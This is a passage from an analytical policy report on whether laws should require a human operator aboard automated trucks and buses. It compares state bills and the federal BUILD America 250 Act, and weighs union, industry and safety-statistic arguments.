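This avoids the braking problem, since a regulator does not have to react within a second. But it gives little guidance on whether a particular truck should have someone on board, and the ITF acknowledges that the necessary technical skills are concentrated in private companies. If a regulator cannot evaluate a company's evidence, it is a weak substitute for even a slow operator.

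*The Power and Promise of AI* (2026), from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, discusses human-in-the-loop protocols, in which a person reviews a machine's decisions before they take effect. Such a review would suit one of the publication's examples, a hypothetical program that suspends driving licences after analysing public records and traffic cameras, but it would not suit a truck that is already moving.

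For automated vehicles, the National Academies describe a different method called the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company must show that it will keep risk as low as reasonably practicable. It can start small and expand once it has clear evidence of a safety benefit, while regulators continue to monitor it. The robotaxi company Waymo moved from human monitors inside its taxis to remote monitoring only, and published safety statistics during the change.

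Under this method, the need for a person depends on evidence about a particular system on particular roads, so two trucks doing the same task might have different staffing. Rare events are a serious difficulty for the method. A fleet can drive many miles without encountering the event that its software handles badly. The National Academies also cite a 2025 study of their own, which found that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because their statistical assumptions discount rare events.

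Someone may stay on board for reasons unrelated to driving. The companion chapter, *The Power and Promise of Advanced Automation and Autonomy* (2026), predicts that any staff on automated buses would mainly look after customers. A transit agency could therefore have an attendant on every bus but nobody able to take over the driving.

### One driver, several trucks

In *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose having one professional driver in a lead truck, with automated trucks following it, instead of an operator in every cab. The driver handles work zones, bad weather and other situations that call for judgement. The followers control their own speed and spacing and exchange data with the other trucks. Developers would also build the followers so that they could eventually drive alone.

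In terms of the four stages, the lead driver does much of the analysis and decision-making for the whole group, while the followers gather some of their own information and carry out the movements. This works well when a lane is closed, because the driver choosing the path can see the worker's signals. The driver might also be able to get a follower moving again after it has stopped on the shoulder. Lu and colleagues expect a human leader to be especially useful in winter, when snow hides lane markings and interferes with lidar, and in remote regions, where data connections are poor and help is far away.

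A merge is harder for a platoon because the trucks need one very long gap or several shorter ones, and a car may cut in between them. The lead driver cannot react to that car in time, so the follower has to brake by itself. Lu and colleagues' term for their design, "human-in-the-loop", really fits only the lead truck. In the other trucks, the fastest and most dangerous decisions remain automated, much as they would in a driverless truck.

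The paper outlines the system but does not test it. Its evidence that trucking needs more automation is a review of 53 major truck crashes in North America between 2021 and 2026, based on official reports and news coverage. The review attributes 31 crashes (58.5%) to truck drivers and 13 (24.5%) to other road users. Mechanical failure and bad weather or surroundings each account for less than 10%.

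Severe crashes can have different causes. In Alabama in 2021, a truck driver did not react to a stationary queue, and automation might have helped. In British Columbia in 2024, a wheel came off a dump truck and hit an oncoming car. A proper inspection before the trip, by a person or a device, would have prevented that crash.

The percentages are much less useful. Lu and colleagues give no rule for selecting the crashes, and news outlets probably prefer those that killed several people or led to criminal charges. Even if the 53 had been a random sample, the margin of error on the truck drivers' share would be about 13 percentage points. Some attributions are also doubtful. Lu and colleagues use a 2025 tunnel fire in Wyoming to illustrate truck drivers' inexperience and poor judgement, though they report that a pickup lost control first. They attribute a rollover in British Columbia to illegal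 overtaking, but the headline of the news item they cite refers to brake failure.

The review has no data on miles driven, so it cannot give a crash rate, and it does not estimate how many of the 53 crashes a platoon would have prevented. It also leaves out cases where a driver avoided a crash, although the proposal relies on drivers being good at avoiding them.

If truck drivers cause most severe crashes, that is a poor argument for putting one driver in charge of several trucks. A tired lead driver could run into stationary traffic with two trucks following closely, unless automatic braking intervened. Supporters could reply that using one driver for three trucks would mean fewer tired drivers on the road, and that carriers could reserve the job for their best drivers. Both points may be true, but the crash review does not test them.

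The table compares the schemes on five tasks. Most entries are inferences from a scheme's general advice, and step numbers refer to the ten-step scale.

| Task | Fitts's list | Parasuraman and colleagues, for the choice itself | Kandikatla and Radeljić | Lu and colleagues | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a route | Machine calculates; person judges unusual conditions | Step 7 or above for ordinary loads; step 5 if an error could be dangerous | Person monitors, or approves if the stakes are high | Not covered | Little |
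| Joining a highway | Machine measures gaps; person judges what other drivers will do | Step 5 if there is time to approve; otherwise step 7 or above | Person approves | Driver chooses for the lead truck; followers need gaps of their own | Whether a person can approve a gap before it moves |
| Emergency braking | Machine | Step 7 or above, because nobody can decide in time | Person confirms or keeps command | Followers brake by themselves | Whether high stakes justify waiting for a person |
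| Passing a closed lane | Person interprets the scene; machine can steer | Step 4 or 5 | Person approves or keeps command | Lead driver chooses the path | Whether each truck needs its own person |
| Starting to unload fuel | Machine measures; person checks | Step 5, with an automatic shut-off | Person keeps command | Not covered | Whether the person decides or only approves |

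## Which laws and bills require a person on board, and for which trips?

Laws that require a person on board apply to a kind of vehicle or trip, and someone must be aboard from start to finish. Engineers can be more selective, for example by automating a tanker's merge onto a highway and leaving its fuel delivery to a person. American lawmakers have mostly chosen which trips require a person based on the truck's weight, the cargo or the passengers.

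Few of these proposals have become law. Colorado's governor vetoed two of them, the main federal bill stalled before a House vote, and Kentucky's legislators set their requirement to expire in July 2026. The table lists each measure's last reported stage.

| Measure | Trips covered | Duty of the person on board | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB26-1286 | Trucks rated at 26,001 lb or more | Hold a commercial licence, monitor, and intervene if necessary; sit in the driver's seat with hazardous loads | Vetoed May 2026, a year after a similar bill |
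| Kentucky's 2024 law | Automated trucks over 62,000 lb | Be on board | Set to end after July 2026 |
| Alaska HB217 | Trucks over 10,000 lb carrying goods | Be qualified to drive and ready to take over | Passed House; in Senate, May 2026 |
| New York S7956 | Vehicles over 10,000 lb | Be licensed and ride along | In committee, early 2026 |
| Nevada SB 395 | Vehicles over 26,000 lb, with more than two axles, or able to carry eight or more passengers | Hold a commercial licence, have training, and sit where they can take over | Introduced March 2025 |
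| Minnesota HF3810/SF4014 | Driverless trucks of any weight | Be licensed and sit in the driver's seat | In committee, April 2026 |
| Florida H1469 | Commercial vehicles carrying goods or passengers | Be licensed and inside the vehicle | Introduced 2026 |
| Alabama SB222 | Oversized or overweight loads that need a special permit | Be on board as a driver | Passed Senate; in House, April 2026 |
| Federal BUILD America 250 Act | Mainly children; hazardous loads that need warning placards; all Level 3 trips | Be on board; at Level 3, be licensed and in the driver's seat | Committee approved May 2026; no House vote by early December |
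| Federal AMERICA DRIVES Act | None at Levels 4 and 5 | None | Introduced July 2025 |

### Weight

Weight is the most common criterion for requiring a person on board, probably because it is easy to define and heavier trucks do more damage. The thresholds vary widely, starting at 10,000 pounds in the Alaska and New York bills, which would cover many delivery trucks. Colorado and Nevada chose about 26,000 pounds, roughly the weight above which American drivers need a commercial driver's licence. Kentucky's threshold of 62,000 pounds covers mostly loaded tractor-trailers.

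The weight threshold affects what licence a bill can sensibly require. Many vehicles just above 10,000 pounds do not need a commercial licence, and Alaska's HB217 would accept anyone legally qualified to drive the vehicle, according to Land Line's *States move to slam brakes on self-driving trucks*. The bill's supporters cited the state's severe weather and a lack of proof that automated trucks can handle snow and ice, but the requirement is based on weight, so it would also apply on dry roads in summer.

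Whether a truck needs a person on board can also depend on whether the law uses its actual weight or the manufacturer's weight rating. Colorado's bill used the manufacturer's rating, so an empty truck would have needed an operator just as a full one would. Kentucky's rule applies to trucks "weighing more than 62,000 pounds", according to Land Line's *Self-driving trucks roll back into statehouse fights*. If that means actual weight, a truck could need a person on board on the way to a delivery but not on the empty trip back.

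Kentucky previously required human drivers in the trailing trucks of a platoon. A 2024 law, enacted over Governor Andy Beshear's veto, allowed fully autonomous platoons but required a person in the heaviest automated trucks for about two years. A later bill, HB223, would require a licensed driver in every platoon truck and a commercial licence holder in any fully autonomous truck. That would remove most of the reason for having one professional driver lead several automated trucks.

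Nevada's SB 395 would have required a human operator in autonomous vehicles that met any one of three thresholds, for weight, number of axles or number of passengers. The axle threshold would have covered most tractor-trailers regardless of weight, and the passenger threshold would have covered small buses. The requirement would have applied to testing as well as ordinary operation. Safety+Health's *Nevada bill would require human operators in autonomous trucks and buses* reports that the operator would have needed training in how to shut the vehicle off.

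A Florida bill, S1258, would instead base the requirement on the type of delivery. Autonomous trucks could not deliver goods directly to businesses for use or retail sale without a licensed operator inside. A truck running between two of a carrier's own terminals might not need one, though it would use the same highways as a truck bound for a supermarket.

### What Colorado would have required of the operator

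Colorado's *House Bill 26-1286* is unusually explicit about the person's duties. They had to be in the cab and hold the right commercial licence for the vehicle, with any endorsement it needed. They also had to monitor the truck while it drove on the road, be prepared to intervene, and do so if necessary to prevent illegal or unsafe driving.

The bill required the operator to sit in the driver's seat only if the truck carried hazardous materials. With any other load, the operator could be elsewhere in the cab, including the passenger seat, where they could watch the road but normally could not reach the brake pedal. The bill would therefore have made someone responsible for stopping unsafe driving without ensuring that they had the controls to do it. Nevada's bill avoided this by requiring the operator to be where they could take over manually, and Minnesota's HF3810 did so by requiring them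 to be in the driver's seat for every load.

The penalty was $1,000 for a first conviction and $2,000 for a second, doubling after that, plus a $150 surcharge each time. Because the conditions included monitoring, an inattentive operator would have been as much a violation as an empty cab. Inattention would have been harder to police, because an officer in the next lane can see an empty seat but can't easily tell whether an operator has been watching the road.

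The bill would also have required the chief of the state patrol to report on the rule's safety effects by November 2030, and the operator requirement would have expired in September 2031 unless lawmakers renewed it. Because no heavy truck could legally have run in Colorado without an operator, the patrol would have needed to compare Colorado with states that allow empty cabs, where roads and weather differ, to estimate how the operators affected safety.

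### The compromise that failed

Governor Jared Polis vetoed the first version of this requirement, HB25-1122, in May 2025. Lawmakers then tried to bypass him with HB26-1286, which originally would have asked voters whether to ban self-driving trucks over 26,000 pounds, according to Land Line's *Autonomous trucks spark state-by-state fight over safety and jobs* (2026). After that version missed a House deadline, its supporters replaced the ballot measure with the earlier on-board requirement and passed the bill in the last days of the session.

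The House passed the bill 59 to 4 and the Senate passed it 27 to 8, but Governor Polis vetoed it on 28 May 2026. The veto appears in the legislative history in Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026), although a summary on the same page still describes the bill as enacted.

In his veto letter, quoted in Aspen Public Radio's *Gov. Polis vetoes first bills of the Colorado session* (2026), Polis wrote that he had worked with the bill's sponsors on possible compromises, including one that would have required a person only in automated vehicles that carried hazardous materials or were oversized or overweight. They did not reach agreement, and Polis said he was disappointed. He objected to the broad version mainly because he thought that automated trucks could reduce crashes and that the bill would make Colorado fall behind states such as Texas and Arizona.

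The compromise would have required an operator only in trucks carrying hazardous or oversized loads. Most heavy freight is neither, so most automated trucks could have run with nobody aboard. The bill would then have lost nearly all its value to a sponsor concerned about drivers' jobs. A sponsor mainly worried about the worst crashes might have found the offer attractive, since it kept an operator in trucks whose cargo could burn or explode.

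Alabama's SB222 would require a human driver on board for any oversized or overweight load that needs a special permit. The state already allowed platoons and did not require a human driver inside. Alabama's transportation department asked for the change, arguing that trained drivers should handle massive loads. A permit-based rule is also relatively easy to apply, because carriers already have to tell the state about these trips before they start, and officials could check then who will be on board.

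Requiring an operator based on a truck's cargo creates a practical problem that requiring one based on its weight does not. A carrier might need an operator for a tractor on Monday, when it pulls a tank of petrol, but not on Tuesday, when it pulls furniture. The carrier would have to keep licensed people available for occasional trips, and they would get less practice than someone who rides in a truck every day.

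### States moving the other way

Some legislatures have considered bills that would expressly allow trucks to run with no one in the cab. Missouri's HB2069 would have permitted driverless trucks and cars that met safety, insurance and certification standards, and barred cities from regulating them. It passed the House, but the Senate did not bring it to a final vote before the 2026 session ended.

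Ohio's HB1034 would let a fully autonomous truck travel with nobody inside, but a human driver who is inside while the system is driving would have to watch the road and be ready to take control immediately. If "driver" covers anyone aboard who is licensed to drive the truck, that person could not rest in the sleeper berth while the truck drives itself. The bill's sponsor is expected to reintroduce it in early 2027, according to Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?*

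Pennsylvania's House has voted for a one-year study instead. The union Teamsters California sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles in August 2026 over new regulations, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026).

### The BUILD America 250 Act

The most detailed federal proposal is part of the *Building Unrivaled Infrastructure and Long-term Development for America's 250th Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a five-year, $580 billion highway and transit bill. Sam Graves, the Republican who chaired the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, introduced it on 19 May 2026, with Rick Larsen, the committee's senior Democrat, among the cosponsors. The committee approved it 62 to 2 three days later (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 2026). The full House never voted on it, although the law firm Holland & Knight titled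 its summary *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026).

The bill covers commercial vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 that operate in interstate commerce. Federal law counts a vehicle as commercial if it weighs at least 10,001 pounds, carries many passengers or transports hazardous materials, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*, another law firm's analysis. Most robotaxis don't meet that definition.

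A human operator would have to be physically present when the vehicle carries mainly children, or when it carries "placarded" hazardous materials, meaning types and amounts that require warning signs on the outside of the truck. At Level 3, a fallback driver would also have to sit in the driver's seat whatever the load, much as federal rules already require.

It is unclear whether the rule on children covers an empty school bus returning to the depot or a bus on an ordinary local route. Sidley describes a restriction on vehicles "primarily used to transport minors", which would cover the empty bus. Peters and colleagues and School Bus Fleet describe a restriction that applies when the vehicle is transporting mainly children, which would not cover it. Since the bill's framework is for interstate commerce, it may not apply to a bus that takes pupils to a school in the same district, and state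 law would then determine whether anyone had to be on board.

### City buses and coaches

The committee's bill does not extend the on-board requirement to public transit or motorcoaches. An amendment from Representative Chuy García, an Illinois Democrat, would have required an operator on automated buses and coaches designed for more than eight passengers (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, *Amendment Offered by Mr. García of Illinois*, 2026). The requirement would have lasted ten years, and the President could have extended it by up to a year at a time, to a maximum of fifteen years.

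The requirement might well have continued after that, because the amendment also provided for a permanent one unless the federal bus testing facility determined that human operators were no longer necessary for nine listed functions. Only one of the nine is taking control when the automated system fails. The others include helping disabled passengers to board, dealing with unruly passengers, alerting the police and inspecting the brakes. The last is to "make ethical judgments based on intuition, philosophy, and moral values", and it is hard to imagine a test that would show a human was no longer needed for that.

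Peters and colleagues' summary of the approved bill and ITS America's *Summary of Surface Transportation Reauthorization Legislation* (2026) mention an on-board operator only for children and hazardous materials, so García's proposal to extend the requirement to transit evidently failed. The bill does let the Department of Transportation set extra training or licence requirements for certain staff in transit, coach, school bus and hazardous-materials operations. It also provides for facilities to test automated transit buses.

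### Would the person on board need a licence?

The licensing rules for the operator on a fuel truck or school bus are unclear. Peters and colleagues report that remote drivers and fallback drivers must hold a licence for the vehicle. ITS America's list of people who need a licence includes remote assistants and fallback-ready users, the SAE term for people who must take over when a Level 3 system prompts them. Sidley's list adds "safety drivers". None of the three sources expressly includes the operator whom the bill requires for children or hazardous loads.

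The bill itself appears not to have required the operator to hold a licence. Among other changes, García's amendment would have inserted "properly qualified and licensed to operate the vehicle" after the word "operator". He would have had little reason to add those words if the clause already required a licence.

This matters most at Level 4, where there is no fallback-ready user. If the licence rules cover only fallback and remote staff, a carrier might satisfy the on-board clause with an attendant who could leave the truck and call the fire service but could not drive. A court could rule that an "operator" must be able to operate the vehicle, and Sidley's term "safety drivers" may be meant to include this person. Colorado's legislators removed the doubt with one phrase, and the bill could have done the same.

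The two measures also divide responsibility differently. Colorado's bill allowed the system to be used only if the operator monitored it and prevented unsafe driving. Under the federal bill, the manufacturer of a Level 4 or Level 5 vehicle would normally take on a human driver's duties for real-time driving, even in a tanker with a person on board. Cannon (2026), in *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*, adds that the manufacturer has these duties even when the vehicle fails to notice that it has left its design domain or fails to reach a minimal risk condition.

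Older rules might require some of the work done by the person on board anyway. The Department of Transportation could not exempt automated trucks from vehicle inspections or from existing requirements for someone to attend hazardous loads.

### A safety case for the rest

For most freight, the bill would require evidence of safety rather than a person on board. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a performance-based safety standard. To meet it, a manufacturer would make a safety case that its vehicle provides "an equivalent or greater level of safety" than a commercial vehicle driven by a human. The safety case would describe the vehicle's hardware and software, design domain, engineering methods and protections against cyberattack, among other things. Manufacturers would also have to report serious crashes.

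The manufacturer would certify its own vehicle, as it already does under federal vehicle standards. Those standards generally set specific tests, such as a maximum stopping distance, that anyone with the right equipment can repeat. With a safety case, regulators would have to judge an argument, and Sidley expects questions about how they would do so. The comparison with a human driver is also imprecise, because a truck could be safer than the average across all drivers, including tired and drunk ones, and still be less safe than an experienced driver with a clean record.

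The safety case does not remove the requirement for an on-board operator when a vehicle carries children or placarded loads. A truck hauling petrol would need someone aboard even if its manufacturer had proved it safer than a human-driven truck. Sidley asks whether barring driverless operation on these trips could make them less safe.

The bill would settle some of the questions about remote staff that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration left open in 2023. Remote drivers, and at least those remote assistants who perform part of the driving task, would need a commercial licence. According to Peters and colleagues, the time these workers spend monitoring a vehicle would count as driving time under the hours-of-service rules. These workers would also have to be in the United States, as would the dispatchers of driverless vehicles.

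Accounts differ on whether the bill would require a limit on how many trucks one person could oversee. Cannon reported that the department must set a maximum. Peters and colleagues, who wrote after the committee had amended the bill, reported that a new committee of industry, labour, police and safety representatives would make recommendations on a limit, among other topics. Those recommendations might not lead to a rule, so a carrier could not assume there would be a limit.

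### Would states keep their own requirements?

Sidley reads the federal bill much more narrowly than its supporters often do, and its reading better fits how the bill would work. Supporters often say the bill would end conflicts between state laws. Don Burnette, who runs the truck developer Kodiak AI, told Cannon that it would replace "today's patchwork of state regulations with a single federal standard".

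The bill would extend an existing power to cover automated trucks. The Department of Transportation can already set aside a state law on commercial vehicle safety if the law is stricter than a federal regulation and either has no safety benefit, is incompatible with the federal regulation, or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. The department has to make that finding itself, in an administrative proceeding. A trucking company cannot use the provision to challenge the state law in court.

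If Colorado enacted its rule after the federal bill became law, its requirement for an operator in every heavy truck would be stricter than the federal one, which would cover only children and placarded loads. The state would argue that its rule improved safety, and carriers would argue that changing crews at the border burdened interstate trade. Colorado's requirement would stand unless the department sided with the carriers. Federal officials have seldom used their power to override state rules. When they used it in 2018 against California's rules on drivers' meal and rest breaks, a federal appeals court upheld the decision under a doctrine of deference to agencies that courts no longer apply.

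### The AMERICA DRIVES Act

The *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (2025), a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in July by California Republican Vince Fong, would allow Level 4 and Level 5 commercial vehicles to operate in interstate commerce without a human driver, either on board or remote. It makes no exception for school buses or petrol tankers and does not require a safety case.

Fong's bill would also have required the Department of Transportation to rewrite its regulations by the end of September 2027 so that rules on working hours, drug tests and licences did not apply to an automated system with nobody aboard. It would have barred the department from issuing rules that unduly burdened carriers using automated trucks. The bill mentions remote assistance only in a definition. Carriers could have used a remote worker to help a stuck truck, but would not have had to employ one.

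The bill's stated purpose is to clarify the preemption of state laws that require a human occupant. Its main provision grants permission to operate rather than listing the state laws it overrides. For an interstate trip, this would probably have had the same effect as listing them, because a state could hardly punish a carrier for doing what a federal statute expressly allowed.

*Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026), a press release from Congressman Vince Fong's office, presented the BUILD America 250 Act as carrying this framework forward. The committee's version does keep some of it, including the permission to use warning beacons on the cab. But the release also lists exemptions from human-specific rules and a ban on regulations that single out automated vehicles. These seem inconsistent with the committee's version, which requires licences for remote staff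 and a safety case for automated trucks alone. The release seems to describe the bill Fong wrote better than the one the committee approved.

### What happened to the federal bill

Congress had intended to pass a new highway law before the old one expired on 30 September 2026, but instead extended the old law to 11 December. Less than two weeks before the new deadline, Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) reported that a full bill was highly unlikely to pass by then and that Congress would probably need another extension, perhaps of six months or a year.

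An extension would continue funding for roads and transit, but it would presumably not include the new rules for automated trucks. The bill expires with the current Congress in early January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce it or write a new one. Democrats won control of the House in the November elections. Larsen, who cosponsored the bill, is expected to chair the committee, while Graves and García will both have left. Until a federal rule exists, state law determines whether anyone must ride in a Level 4 petrol tanker to supervise its driving.

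## Why do people favour or oppose requiring a person on board?

Unions and many state legislators want a person aboard automated trucks because they consider the software unproven, and because heavy trucks can do severe damage and drivers need the work. Developers and the governors who vetoed such rules expect the software to make fewer mistakes than human drivers, and think that requiring a paid person in the cab would hold it back. Others would require a person only for certain loads, or only until there is better evidence of safety. Each side also relies on an argument that proves less than it seems to. Opponents cite the share of crashes that involve human error, and supporters say that someone has to be accountable.

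### The case for a person in the cab

The International Brotherhood of Teamsters, a union that represents 1.3 million people, leads the campaign for a requirement. In 2023 it proposed that federal policy require someone with a commercial licence in every automated truck and let states set stricter rules (Safety+Health, *Teamsters call for strong federal oversight of driverless trucks*). In May 2026 a union spokesman promised to fight any "dangerous" bill that lacked a human operator requirement. Williams (2026) reported in *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* that labour groups had already blocked bills favourable to developers in at least eight states that year.

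Supporters of requiring a person on board want more evidence of safety before trucks run without a driver, because a loaded tractor-trailer can weigh 80,000 pounds, roughly 20 times as much as a car. Speaking for the Teamsters, Cole Scandaglia told a Senate subcommittee that the only federal duty specific to automated vehicles was to report significant crashes (*Testimony of Cole Scandaglia*, 2026). A Teamsters official in Houston said the driverless trucks then on Texas roads could not drive in most bad weather.

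Supporters also see a trained driver as a backup that does not depend on the software. Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* (2026) describes Jonathan Wood, a South Carolina truck driver who has had to override his automatic brakes when they locked up with nothing in the way. Wood, who spent 21 years in aviation maintenance, points out that airliners have had automation for decades but still need two pilots.

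His braking example shows the value of a person who is already driving. An operator in a Level 4 truck would watch a system drive, possibly for hours, and the Teamsters' own evidence from the railways suggests that this is a weaker safeguard. Scandaglia testified that some railroads require engineers to use throttle-control software for as much as 95% of a trip. When the software fails, an engineer may have to take over in a difficult situation with little or no warning. Scandaglia feared that engineers would lose their skills and proposed a minimum amount of manual driving. Such a minimum might also help truck operators, but Colorado's bill did not include one.

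Supporters of requiring a person on board openly cite jobs as a reason. Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, who led the California Labor Federation, estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state, according to Fortune (2023). Senator Pete Harckham, a sponsor in New York, cited both public safety and job security, as Land Line reported. Scandaglia told senators that driving trucks was the most common occupation for American men without a college degree.

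Brian Norman of the Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank, sees protecting jobs as the real motive. In the Washington Examiner's *Embracing the future* (2026), he compared the bills to "featherbedding", the old railway practice of using labour rules to preserve unnecessary jobs. Even if he is right about the motive, a union's safety arguments could still be sound. Developers also have money at stake. Aurora expects to grow from 200 driverless trucks at the end of 2026 to 30,000 by 2030, according to Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* (2026).

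Support extends beyond unions. Highway safety advocates backed a 2023 California bill, and Colorado's bill had Republican and Democratic sponsors. But the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1286* (2026) lists the state's transportation department and State Patrol among the witnesses against the bill, without giving their reasons.

### The case against

The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA, 2026), whose members include Aurora, Kodiak and Waymo, told Colorado senators that the bill would "effectively prohibit" automated trucking in the state. The bill allowed automated trucks with a licensed operator, so AVIA was predicting that the requirement would make them unprofitable. Such trips are possible, since Kodiak delivered more than 1,300 loads for IKEA with an observer aboard. But a carrier that has to pay an operator saves little on wages, and the truck may have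 to stop when the operator reaches the legal limit on working hours.

The Teamsters largely agree with this account of the economics. Scandaglia said the primary motive for automation was to eliminate labour costs. If both sides are right, a general requirement would mostly keep human drivers at the wheel, and only a few automated trucks would run with someone watching. Carriers might still buy the systems if the systems prevented enough crashes to pay for themselves.

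AVIA also argued that automated trucks could ease a shortage of drivers, which it put at 78,000 and expected to double by 2031. It cited a federally funded study's prediction that automating long-haul trucking would produce a net gain of 26,400 to 35,100 jobs a year. Many truck drivers could still lose their jobs even if the economy gained jobs overall, and Scandaglia doubted that any new jobs would offer comparable pay.

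Two of the industry's mileage totals do not separate driverless trucks from robotaxis. AVIA said in its letter that automated vehicles had driven more than 145 million miles on American roads, and eight days later AVIA (2026) told Congress that its members had driven more than 360 million. AVIA also said that no state that authorised automated vehicles required a human observer. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado had written much the same in his 2025 veto letter, quoted by Truck Driver News. Kentucky's temporary requirement for the heaviest trucks appears to have been an exception both times.

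The governors who vetoed these bills also argue that regulators can judge safety without a blanket rule. In his *AB 316 Veto Message* (2023), Newsom argued that California's Department of Motor Vehicles already had the authority to regulate automated trucks and suspend permits. His *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024) cited the department's draft rules, which would restrict heavy automated vehicles to roads with speed limits of at least 50 miles per hour and make companies qualify for driverless operation in stages. Polis relied on an existing state task force, according to Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks*.

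Unlike a statute that requires a person on board, a regulator can treat good and bad automated systems differently, but only if it has the skill and data to tell them apart. The Teamsters evidently do not trust California's Department of Motor Vehicles to do so. They have sued it over rules that let companies seek permits for driverless heavy trucks (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026).

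Norman argues that rules should follow "performance, not headcount", and that requiring a driver does not improve safety if a truck can operate safely without one. But safety is a matter of degree, and a truck that crashes less often than human drivers do may still make some mistakes that a person on board could correct. Norman's evidence comes from Waymo's cars, which are much lighter than the trucks he defends.

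### Positions in between

Several opponents of a general requirement would accept a narrow one. Polis's failed compromise in Colorado would have covered school buses as well as unusual loads, according to the Miami Herald's *Gov. Jared Polis' first vetoes of year include social media warrants bill* (2026). California's 2024 draft went further for some trips by barring heavy automated vehicles from carrying passengers or hazardous materials at all. AVIA gave "strong support" to the federal BUILD America 250 Act, although that bill would require a person on board vehicles carrying children or placarded hazardous loads. In its letter, AVIA praised other provisions and did not object to this one.

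A requirement can also be temporary. California's 2023 bill would have kept drivers in heavy automated trucks for at least five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). The requirement in Colorado's 2026 bill would have expired after about five years. Wood would tie the end of a requirement to evidence instead of a date. He opposes removing professional drivers "before the safety case is proven", and he wants independent testers, not manufacturers, to check the proof. He cites Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning about letting companies certify their own products.

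The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small trucking businesses and professional drivers, shares Wood's concern about proof. Its position differs from the Teamsters', though people sometimes group the two together. OOIDA once backed a Missouri bill that would have required a trained person in every automated vehicle, as its publication Land Line reported in *OOIDA backs Missouri bill prohibiting driverless trucks*. But in 2026 it wrote to Congress asking mainly for independent validation and data.

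OOIDA's *Opposition to H.R. 7390, SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) objected to a separate House bill on automated vehicles because companies would have to show the government their safety cases only on request. OOIDA wanted companies to report performance before anything went wrong, and wanted anyone who drives or assists a truck remotely to hold a commercial licence. It did not ask for a driver on board, and a rule on remote staff would matter much less if every truck had a driver in it.

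Two months later, OOIDA's *Truckers Support the BUILD America 250 Act* (2026) strongly endorsed the federal highway bill, which would let most freight travel with nobody in the cab. OOIDA liked the bill's provisions on truck parking, access to toilets and freight fraud, but called its self-certification clause "very troubling". It still says there is no substitute for a well-trained driver. OOIDA is best described as a sceptic of driverless trucks that has supported an on-board requirement in the past and now mainly demands proof.

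### What the 94% figure measures

AVIA says human error causes the overwhelming majority of traffic deaths, and in his 2026 veto Polis called it the leading cause of crashes, according to Kiowa County Press' *Governor Polis vetoes 4 bills passed by Colorado Legislature* (2026). Advocates of automation often put the share at 94%, a figure from *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey*, a 2015 report by Santokh Singh for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator.

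The survey's investigators examined 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007, all involving cars or other light vehicles. For each crash, they identified the event that made it unavoidable, such as a car leaving its lane, and then the "critical reason", the immediate reason for that event. They assigned the critical reason to a driver in about 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in about 2%, and to the surroundings in about 2%. The reason was unknown in the rest.

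Each crash got only one critical reason, usually the last failure in a chain. If a driver with worn tyres takes an unlit bend too fast and leaves the road, the critical reason might be speed, even though better tyres or lighting could also have prevented the crash. In the report, Singh warned readers not to interpret the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as an assignment of fault.

The figure also does not measure how many crashes automation would prevent. Software can misjudge a gap or drive too fast for the conditions, as people do. In 2020, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used the same survey to estimate that only about a third of the crashes happened purely because drivers failed to perceive a hazard or were incapacitated. Automated vehicles would avoid many of the others only if designers made them cautious enough.

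Software can also cause crashes that a human would have avoided. If human error were the critical reason for 94 of 100 crashes, and software prevented 60 of those but caused 20 new ones, 60 crashes would remain, a reduction of 40%. The survey can't be used to estimate how many crashes software would prevent or cause, because it includes no automated vehicles and none of the many occasions when a driver avoided a crash.

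Trucks raise a further problem, because the error is often made by someone other than the truck driver. The federal Large Truck Crash Causation Study, which covered serious crashes from 2001 to 2003, assigned the critical reason to the truck's side for about 55% of the trucks involved, and to the driver in 87% of those cases, so truck drivers' errors were the critical reason for a little under half of the trucks. An automated truck cannot stop a car from drifting into its lane, though it might brake sooner. This gives some support to Nate McCarty, a union driver who complained in CBS News' *Coloradans could vote on requiring human operators in autonomous trucks* (2026) that Polis had grouped professional drivers with other motorists.

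Under an on-board requirement the software still drives, so a truck with an operator avoids most of the same human driving errors as one with nobody on board. Reducing human error is therefore a reason to automate trucks, but it is a reason to remove the operator only if the requirement would keep carriers from automating, or if operators would cause more crashes than they prevented.

### Does a person on board make anyone accountable?

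If a driver causes a crash, a state can take away their licence, a court can punish them, and investigators can ask them what happened. Software cannot be held accountable in these ways. Supporters of requiring a person on board worry that companies will avoid responsibility too. The Teamsters campaigned for a human operator in Texas while opposing a bill that they said would make developers harder to sue.

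The person in the cab may be the wrong one to blame for a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish examined accidents including Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447. She argued that people tend to blame a failure on a human who had little control over the automated system involved. She compared that person to a car's crumple zone, because they take the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a crumple zone takes the force of a crash and protects the people inside. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

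Colorado's bill could have produced the same result, since it penalised the individual using the system, who might have been in the passenger seat.

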